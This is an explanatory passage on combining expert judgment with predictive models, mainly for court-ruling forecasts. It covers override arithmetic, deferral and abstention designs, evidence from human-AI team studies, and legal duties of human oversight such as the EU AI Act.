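Suppose people overrode the AI in a fifth of cases in both tasks. Then 40 percent of their overrides were right on the hotel reviews, where overriding lowered accuracy by four points, and more than 92 percent were right on the birds, where it raised accuracy by 17 points. People therefore had good reason to overrule the AI only if they had a better record than it did.

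The average of −0.23 comes from a demanding comparison, between the team and the better of the two scores that the people and the AI achieved alone. The better score partly reflects luck, so the comparison makes the team look slightly worse than it is. A firm also may not know in advance whether its lawyers or its model will be more accurate. The results varied widely too, so the average is a poor guide to any one task. But teams lost most when the AI was stronger than the people, and this finding matters more as models improve, because a human veto that helped with a weak model may hurt with a strong one.

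The experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Teams averaged −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though the evidence for a difference was tentative.

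Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not help on average in Vaccaro's analysis. Berger and colleagues found a clear loss of 0.31 when people got explanations without feedback, and an apparent gain of 0.30 when they got both. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and people need to see results to learn which explanations to trust. But no study in the set assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

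### Wrong advice from language models

Vaccaro's experiments end in mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about professionals who use capable language models. Some of the clearest later trials come from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored well above both groups when the researchers gave it the cases directly, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them.

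People can also rely too much on a model, accepting wrong advice that they would have rejected, or never thought of, when working alone. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 physicians trained in using AI. All received a language model's recommendations for six cases, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six for half of the physicians. Those who got some bad advice scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for those who got only sound advice.

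The planted errors made bad advice much more common than normal. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, physicians lost about 24 points on each of them. If a model were wrong in one case in ten, the same loss per flawed case would lower the average score by only 2.4 points, and the model's good advice might more than make up for that. A lawyer who accepts a model's wrong forecasts as readily as its correct ones shows a sign of overreliance. Some mistakes alone don't show this, since any lawyer who follows a model that is right 80 percent of the time will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

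Both trials concern diagnosis, where a written case usually contains enough information for a good answer. Supreme Court forecasts can't be checked until the justices rule, and neither trial is direct evidence of how lawyers would treat a model's forecast of a pending case.

### From short tasks to officials

Short experiments are good at isolating causes. Logg's team could change only the label on a piece of advice, and Lin's could give feedback to some people and not others. The researchers also knew every outcome, so they did not face the gaps in bail records. These experiments are a sound basis for choosing what to try in an office, such as collecting a lawyer's forecast before showing the model's, or reporting results promptly.

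These experiments are a poor basis for predicting how often an official will override a model. Lin's participants earned a dollar plus a bonus of up to five dollars, and nobody would publicly blame them for a wrong answer. A judge who releases someone when the score recommends detention may face public blame if that turns out to be a mistake. Judges also have years of habit behind them, may have aims besides accuracy, and hear from lawyers who want a particular result. Some of these pressures favor following the score and others favor ignoring it, so we cannot simply scale up a laboratory result. The Dane County trial avoids this problem, but it covers only one county, one simple score and one kind of decision.

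A realistic experiment would be easier to run on court forecasting than on bail, because the court issues a ruling regardless of what the lawyer predicts. A large firm or an insurer could show its lawyers a model's forecast in a random half of their cases and score all the lawyers' forecasts against the rulings. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 65 to 70 percent would take about 1,400 cases in each half. The Supreme Court would take decades to decide that many, but trial courts and tribunals decide far more every year.

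## Rules for following, combining or overruling a model

An office that has both a model and experts needs a rule for the cases in which they disagree. Suppose a law firm lets its lawyers switch its model's forecast from "affirm" to "reverse", or back, when they think it is wrong. If they overrule the model in a share s of all cases and are right in a share q of those, they correct mistakes in sq of the cases and create them in s(1 − q). The difference is the change in accuracy, which gives the formula applied earlier to human–AI teams:

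sq − s(1 − q) = s(2q − 1)

If a model is right 75 percent of the time and lawyers overrule it in a fifth of cases, overall accuracy falls to 71 percent when the lawyers are right in 40 percent of those cases and rises to 81 percent when they are right in 65 percent.

### How strong a reason to overrule must be

To break even, lawyers must be right in half of their overrides, which is hard because a good model makes few mistakes. Lawyers who overruled the 75 percent model at random would be right only a quarter of the time. To reach half, they need reasons that turn up three times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right, or nine times as often with a 90 percent model. If lawyers overrule a 90 percent model in a fifth of cases, they can't gain anything even by catching every mistake, because the other half of their overrides would replace correct forecasts. A firm that upgrades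 its model should therefore expect its lawyers to overrule it less.

The same reasoning applies to a single case if the model gives well-calibrated probabilities. Suppose the justices' questions at oral argument were hostile to the petitioner, and such hostility is three times as common when the petitioner loses. If the model put the chance of reversal at 70 percent, the new evidence lowers it to 44 percent, and the lawyer should switch to "affirm". If the model put it at 90 percent, the evidence lowers it only to 75 percent, and the forecast should stand. This assumes the model's inputs did not include the questions. If they did, the lawyer would be counting the same evidence twice and would overrule the model too often.

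When a forecast has more than two possible outcomes, an override can replace one wrong answer with another. For example, an employment tribunal can find for the worker, find for the employer or order more evidence. With more than two outcomes, the change in accuracy becomes s(q − a), where a is the model's accuracy in the cases where people overruled it.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

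Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but people who act on a forecast usually lose more from some mistakes than from others. For example, a review panel might advise companies on whether to claim a tax refund before a tribunal decides if the tax is lawful. Preparing a claim costs $10,000. A company that claims makes a net gain of $40,000 if the tribunal strikes down the tax and loses its $10,000 if the tribunal upholds it. A company that doesn't claim neither gains nor loses money.

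A model makes the first recommendation, and the panel can reverse it. Changing "don't claim" to "claim" gains $40,000 when the panel is right and loses $10,000 when it is wrong, so it pays if the panel is right more than 20 percent of the time. The opposite change saves $10,000 or forgoes $40,000, so it pays only above 80 percent. In general, an override pays when

q > cost of the mistake it may create / (cost of that mistake + cost of the mistake it may correct)

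Suppose the panel handles 500 disputes in a year and overrules the model in 100 of them.

| Panel's change | Overrides | Right | Gained when right | Lost when wrong | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't claim" to "claim" | 60 | 18 (30%) | $720,000 | $420,000 | +$300,000 |
| "Claim" to "don't claim" | 40 | 28 (70%) | $280,000 | $480,000 | −$200,000 |
| Total | 100 | 46 (46%) | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | +$100,000 |

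The panel lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, but its clients ended up $100,000 better off. They would have gained three times as much if the panel could overrule the model in only one direction, even though the panel was usually wrong when it overruled in that direction.

Part of the panel's gain may come from correcting a badly chosen cutoff. If the model recommends a claim only when the predicted chance that the tribunal will strike down the tax is above 50 percent, it recommends too few claims, because the costs justify claiming at any chance above 20 percent. The office should correct the cutoff first and then measure what the panel adds. Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges with an algorithm at equal release rates for the same reason.

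### Testing whether experts know something the model does not

People working with a model can outperform it over the long run only if they contribute something the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's doesn't show whether they do, because an expert can have valuable information and still use it badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a direct test for such information.

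To test whether an expert knows something a model doesn't, researchers find pairs of cases that are identical in every fact the model uses. Within each pair, they swap the expert's two judgments with a probability of one half. They then recount the expert's errors, and repeat the process many times. If the expert knows nothing beyond the model's facts, the swapped judgments should be about as accurate as the real ones. If the real judgments are more accurate than nearly all the swapped sets, the expert must have noticed something that the model doesn't use.

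The test covered 3,617 emergency-room patients with internal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to hospitalize. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient. The doctors hospitalized 86 percent of the patients, and only 55 percent of their decisions proved right. Hospitalizing only the patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79 percent of the time, but it would have sent home 27 percent of those who needed care, compared with about 1 percent for the doctors. The doctors evidently considered missing an emergency much worse than hospitalizing someone unnecessarily.

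Alur and colleagues then matched 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair changes the number of errors only if the doctors hospitalized just one of the two patients and just one needed it. There were 44 such pairs, and in 42 of them the doctors had hospitalized the right patient. Without extra information, they would have been expected to get about half right. The doctors therefore knew something that no formula using those nine facts could reproduce. They may have learned it by talking to the patients, which can reveal facts the score leaves out, such as the use of blood thinners.

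When a language model's input includes every brief, no two cases have identical inputs, but the test also works on cases with the same forecast. A firm could pair cases to which the model gave nearly equal probabilities of reversal and check whether its lawyers tended to pick out the one that the Court reversed. If the lawyers' calls and the outcomes each varied about as much as usual, a 60-case term would supply about six pairs in which both the calls and the outcomes differed. The lawyers would have to get all six right to pass at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the firm would probably need several terms of data.

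Passing the test means only that a useful combination is possible, so the next step is to find where the expert's information helps. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sort cases into groups within which no practical model can tell high risk from low, then use the expert's judgment to separate the cases in each group. In the emergency-room data, this reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups. An office can then decide for each group whether to ask a doctor. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that algorithms often do better than people on average, but that human judgment can improve forecasts in particular cases, which can be identified beforehand.

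### A model that decides, with listed exceptions

Meehl's broken-leg example suggests following the model's forecast unless the case fits an exception that the office wrote down in advance. A good exception is a fact that any two lawyers would agree on, such as whether the party that won in the lower court has stopped defending the ruling. "Politically sensitive case" is a poor exception because a lawyer who dislikes a forecast can nearly always claim that it applies.

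An office can test a proposed exception on old cases. Suppose that in ten of 400 past cases, the party that won in the lower court had stopped defending the ruling, and the model was wrong in eight of those ten. Reversing all ten forecasts would have corrected eight mistakes and created two. Suppose also that 80 of the 400 cases attracted heavy press coverage, and the model was wrong in 24 of them. Reversing all 80 forecasts would have corrected 24 mistakes and created 56, so press coverage shouldn't be on the list of exceptions, even though the model did somewhat worse than usual in those cases.

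A fixed list of exceptions fails when something decisive happens that nobody foresaw, such as the leak of a draft opinion. An "other" category would let lawyers respond, but without a limit it will gradually replace the list. Exceptions also go out of date. When an office replaces a statistical model with a language model that reads the briefs, the new forecast may already reflect a party's concession. If so, applying the old exception for concessions would reverse a correct forecast.

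### Averaging the forecasts

Averaging uses the expert's opinion in every case and never lets it take over completely. Whether it helps depends on how far the two sides' errors overlap. Let M be the model's Brier score, E the expert's, and C the average product of their errors, where an error is the forecast probability minus the outcome. The Brier score of the simple average is

(M + E + 2C) / 4

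Suppose the model scores 0.16 and the lawyer 0.20. If C is 0.12, the average of their forecasts scores 0.15, which is better than either alone. If C is 0.16, the average scores 0.17, and the firm would have done better with the model alone. C tends to be high in court forecasting because a surprising ruling makes most forecasters wrong at once.

Unequal weights can do better than a simple average. The best weight for the expert is

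(M − C) / (M + E − 2C)

or one third in the example where C is 0.12. It falls to zero when C equals M. These figures have to come from past forecasts, and an office with few of them will probably do as well with equal weights, just as equal weights beat regression in Dawes's small samples.

Averaging a model's forecast with a lawyer's works badly when the lawyer knows a decisive fact. If the model puts the chance of reversal at 90 percent and a lawyer with conclusive evidence puts it at 2 percent, the average is 46 percent, which gives the lawyer's evidence far too little weight. The average is also too moderate when the model and the lawyer have separate evidence that points the same way. Suppose the Court reverses two thirds of the time, and the model and the lawyer each reach 80 percent from different evidence. The combined evidence justifies a forecast of about 89 percent, but the average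 is still 80 percent.

### Sending each case to the more reliable forecaster

Another approach is to give each case to whichever forecaster is more likely to get it right. Researchers call this learning to defer when the model itself learns which cases to hand over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed it as an improvement on older systems that declined to answer whenever they were unsure. Those systems treated every handover as equally costly, whatever the person did with the case. Madras and colleagues instead train the model to minimize the errors of the whole system:

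sum over all cases of [(1 − d) × model's loss + d × expert's loss]

where d is 1 if the model hands over the case and 0 if it keeps it. A loss is a penalty for a bad forecast. To do this well, the model has to learn the expert's weaknesses as well as its own.

For example, a model that detects skin cancer may be poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment. An older system would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should keep those cases despite its uncertainty. It should also keep more of the cases in which the doctor is biased against a particular group, if the model is less biased.

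A law firm could use a simple version without training anything, by comparing its lawyers' record with the model's in each area of law and relying on whichever has the better record for new cases. Results from the 2002 contest suggested trusting the lawyers on judicial power, but it included only eight such cases. If one side were right in 80 percent of an area's cases and the other in 70 percent, and they disagreed in 30 percent, the firm would need about 230 cases in that area to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

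Learned routing can also go wrong in ways that a simple rule does not. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) describes a test in which a model working alone was right 92.9 percent of the time. Every established routing method in the comparison was less accurate, and one ended up handing over every case. The paper was promoting its own new method, which did not have this problem, but the result is a good reason to compare any router with the model alone.

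Most routing methods also assume that an expert's reliability is constant. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a router that uses the time and the expert's recent results, and leaves more cases to the model when the expert is doing badly. In a test on chest X-rays, the system scored 0.84 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 for a router that ignored changes in reliability.

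Their radiologist was simulated, and they exaggerated the decline to tell the methods apart, so the size of the gain does not show what a hospital should expect. Lawyers who forecast a few cases a month are unlikely to show a pattern in reliability over the day, but their reliability could change when a new justice joins the Court, and so could the model's.

### Letting the model abstain

A model can also make no prediction when its confidence is low, leaving those cases to experts. This is easier to set up than learning to defer, because it requires no record of the experts' performance. But it helps only if the experts do better than the model on those cases.

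In the 2024 term, Stiglitz's model was right in all of the roughly 14 cases where it was at least 75 percent confident, but in only about 32 of the other 42. If lawyers had predicted those 42 cases instead, they would have had to be right more than 76 percent of the time to do better than the model, and these were the cases where it was least confident.

Abstention also requires a model that can identify the questions it can't answer correctly. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with 5,314 legal research questions. Each gave a passage in which an American court cites an earlier case, and the task was to choose which of five holdings, or statements of what a court decided, the citation stood for. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a wrong one and made "none of these" the right answer.

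Six language models that answer in text still chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those 1,670 questions. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30 percent, but it abstained on 26 percent of the questions that did have a correct holding. Stronger systems might do better, because most of the models were inexpensive versions and the text models with adjustable reasoning ran at the lowest level above none.

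Two models together were more reliable than one. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4 percent of the questions and needlessly sent 3.0 percent to a person. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4 percent and needless reviews rose to 12.7 percent. Per 100 questions, the check prevented nine wrong citations and added 9.7 needless reviews. The check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review, which it surely is for a lawyer whom a judge might sanction. Demir found that if a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models is to send more than half of the questions to a person.

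A lawyer can look up the answers to Demir's questions but not the outcome of a pending case, so a person who takes over an uncertain forecast from a model may be just as uncertain. Agreement between two models is also weaker evidence in forecasting, because both can fail to anticipate the same surprise.

### What to record

All four designs need a record of the model's forecast, the expert's forecast, the final decision and the outcome. The expert should give a probability before seeing the model's, or nobody will be able to separate the two opinions later. Each design also needs some records of its own.

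| Design | Additional record | What the office can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Listed exceptions | Every case that fits an exception, even if nobody acted on it | How often the model is wrong when each exception applies |
| Averaging | The weights used and any later change to the average | How far the errors overlap, and whether the weights still suit them |
| Routing | Who received each case, when, and what the other side would have forecast | Whether either side has improved or declined on each type of case |
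| Abstention | The forecast the model would have made in each case it gave up | Whether people did better on those cases than the model would have |

A common mistake is to record the expert's opinion only when it prevails. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely hands cases to an expert cannot detect when the expert improves, and they suggest handing over a few extra cases to find out. A law firm can find out more easily by asking lawyers for forecasts in a random fifth of the cases that the model keeps, since the court will rule on all of them anyway. This is harder for an office whose decisions hide the outcome, as bail decisions do, and it may need to assign some cases at random.

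Even with complete records, a firm whose lawyers are right in 60 percent of their overrides would need nearly 200 overrides to have a good chance of showing that their true success rate is above half. At 12 overrides a term, that would take about 16 Supreme Court terms. Firms that handle hundreds of similar trial or tribunal cases a year could collect enough overrides much sooner, though only to assess their lawyers as a group.

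Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only to decide who handles which case. Lawyers who fear for their jobs might follow the model even when they have good reason to overrule it, which would also make the records misleading.

### Predicting a ruling and justifying it

Hart's objection to Holmes implies that a forecast does not establish how a judge should rule. If a model puts an employer's chance of winning at 90 percent, that figure reflects the case's resemblance to others that employers won. Those rulings may have been wrong, and the worker is entitled to have the judge answer the arguments in this case.

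In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and changing the instructions did not make GPT-4o decide more like them.

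GPT-4o's answers would have been a poor forecast of what those judges would do. They might still have been better legal decisions than the judges' own, if courts ought to follow precedent and ignore sympathy. Someone who thinks mercy has a place in judging would disagree, and we cannot settle that disagreement by measuring predictive accuracy. The experiment covers one case and a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about how current models would decide.

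Researchers often have no correct answer against which to score judicial decisions. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared three language models with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is better evidence that models are consistent than that they are accurate, although the paper treats it as a sign that models can be more accurate, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. A rule that always imposed the judges' average sentence would score perfectly on this measure, even if the judges were all too harsh. Consistency still matters to defendants, who might otherwise get very different sentences for the same crime.

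Reliance on forecasts could also slow changes in the law. Stiglitz gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that a majority of the justices were ready to overrule the precedent that allowed segregation. A model trained on earlier decisions would probably have predicted defeat. Marshall went ahead anyway, and Stiglitz accepts that some litigants always will. But forecasts could lead fewer people to bring such cases, including the many minor ones through which courts gradually adapt old rules.

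When more disputes settle, courts also publish fewer explanations of the law. Stiglitz cites research by Issacharoff and Marotta-Wurgler, who found that state courts were deciding fewer cases about electronic consumer contracts and so doing less to develop the law. That study belongs to research on the drawbacks of settlement and private arbitration, so it shows how a shortage of rulings can slow the law's development, but not that forecasts have caused a shortage. But settlement saves the parties money and leaves judges more time for difficult cases. Stiglitz therefore thinks the best amount of predictability lies between none and complete.

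### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of a court case can affect whether the court rules at all. Researchers call a forecast that influences its own outcome performative. Alur and colleagues limit their 2024 method to problems where forecasts do not affect outcomes, and note that the missing outcomes in bail records are a closely related difficulty.

If a model gives a plaintiff a 10 percent chance of winning and the plaintiff drops the case, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. The remaining cases will be those in which one side had reason to doubt the model or was willing to gamble. The model's accuracy on these cases could fall even if its forecasts are as good as before. Stiglitz adds that fewer published decisions would leave less material for training later models, until poor forecasts led people back to court.

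A forecast could also influence the judges, though no study described here has measured such an effect on their rulings. In March 2026, Chief Justice Roberts worried that ruling against a confident algorithmic prediction might take "a great deal of courage", as Stiglitz reports. Suppose a model would be right in 75 percent of cases if judges ignored it, but judges follow it in a tenth of the cases where they would otherwise have ruled against its prediction. Its measured accuracy would rise to 77.5 percent, although the model itself had not improved. An office that sees a published model's accuracy improve should ask whether judges have started to read the forecasts.

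A party can make its case look stronger in settlement talks by running five models and disclosing only the most favorable result. Both sides can prevent this by agreeing on a model before either runs it. Parties may also tailor their filings to a model once they know what inputs it uses. Facts such as which lower court ruled on the case are harder to manipulate, but lawyers can still choose which client to put forward or which claim to press. Anyone who relies on a forecast should check whether the model was trained before people had a reason to influence it.

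Courts have some control over how predictable they are because they produce the data that models use. Stiglitz notes that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., names the judges in a case about two months before argument, partly in the hope that some parties will settle, while three other federal appeals courts wait until the morning of the argument. Unsigned opinions and unpublished dissents also make individual judges harder to predict. The Court of Justice of the European Union uses both, but in an American court they would hide information that the public uses to hold judges to account.

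In France, Article 33 of the justice reform law of March 23, 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional practices. Violations can lead to prison. A model may still forecast a ruling from the facts and the law. The ban makes it harder for parties to pressure individual judges or shop for sympathetic ones, but also harder to discover that some judges treat similar people differently. A French version of the study of 62 American bail judges would face a serious legal obstacle if it used the judges' identities.

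### Legal duties to keep a person in charge

Many governments allow public bodies to use algorithms only if a person oversees the decisions. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such laws, bills and other policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

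Green argues that policies requiring people to check algorithms have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies give false reassurance. An agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

Much of the evidence from bail courts and from experiments on human–AI teams supports Green's doubts. Still, some judges overruled risk scores successfully, and judges in Dane County required less needless cash bail than following the score alone would have. Green does not want governments to remove the overseers or ban algorithms altogether. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. It could start using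 the algorithm only after public review and approval. For a yes-or-no forecast, the evidence should include how often people were right when they overruled it and how much harm the mistakes on each side did.

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard or reverse the system's output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

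None of the listed abilities involves measuring whether overrides improve decisions. A court could give its staff full power to overrule a system and never find out that their overrides were right only 40 percent of the time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates too much on suppliers and does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause overreliance. It also predicts that the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias will be difficult to enforce.

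The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists AI that assists judicial authorities as a high-risk use, with the example of a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases. A law firm's private forecast of a ruling seems to fall outside this category because it is for the firm's clients, not the court.

The oversight duty will apply to high-risk AI systems used in courts from December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the date, partly because the technical standards were late. Courts that already use such systems could record their overrides during the year before the duty begins, to learn whether human oversight improves decisions.
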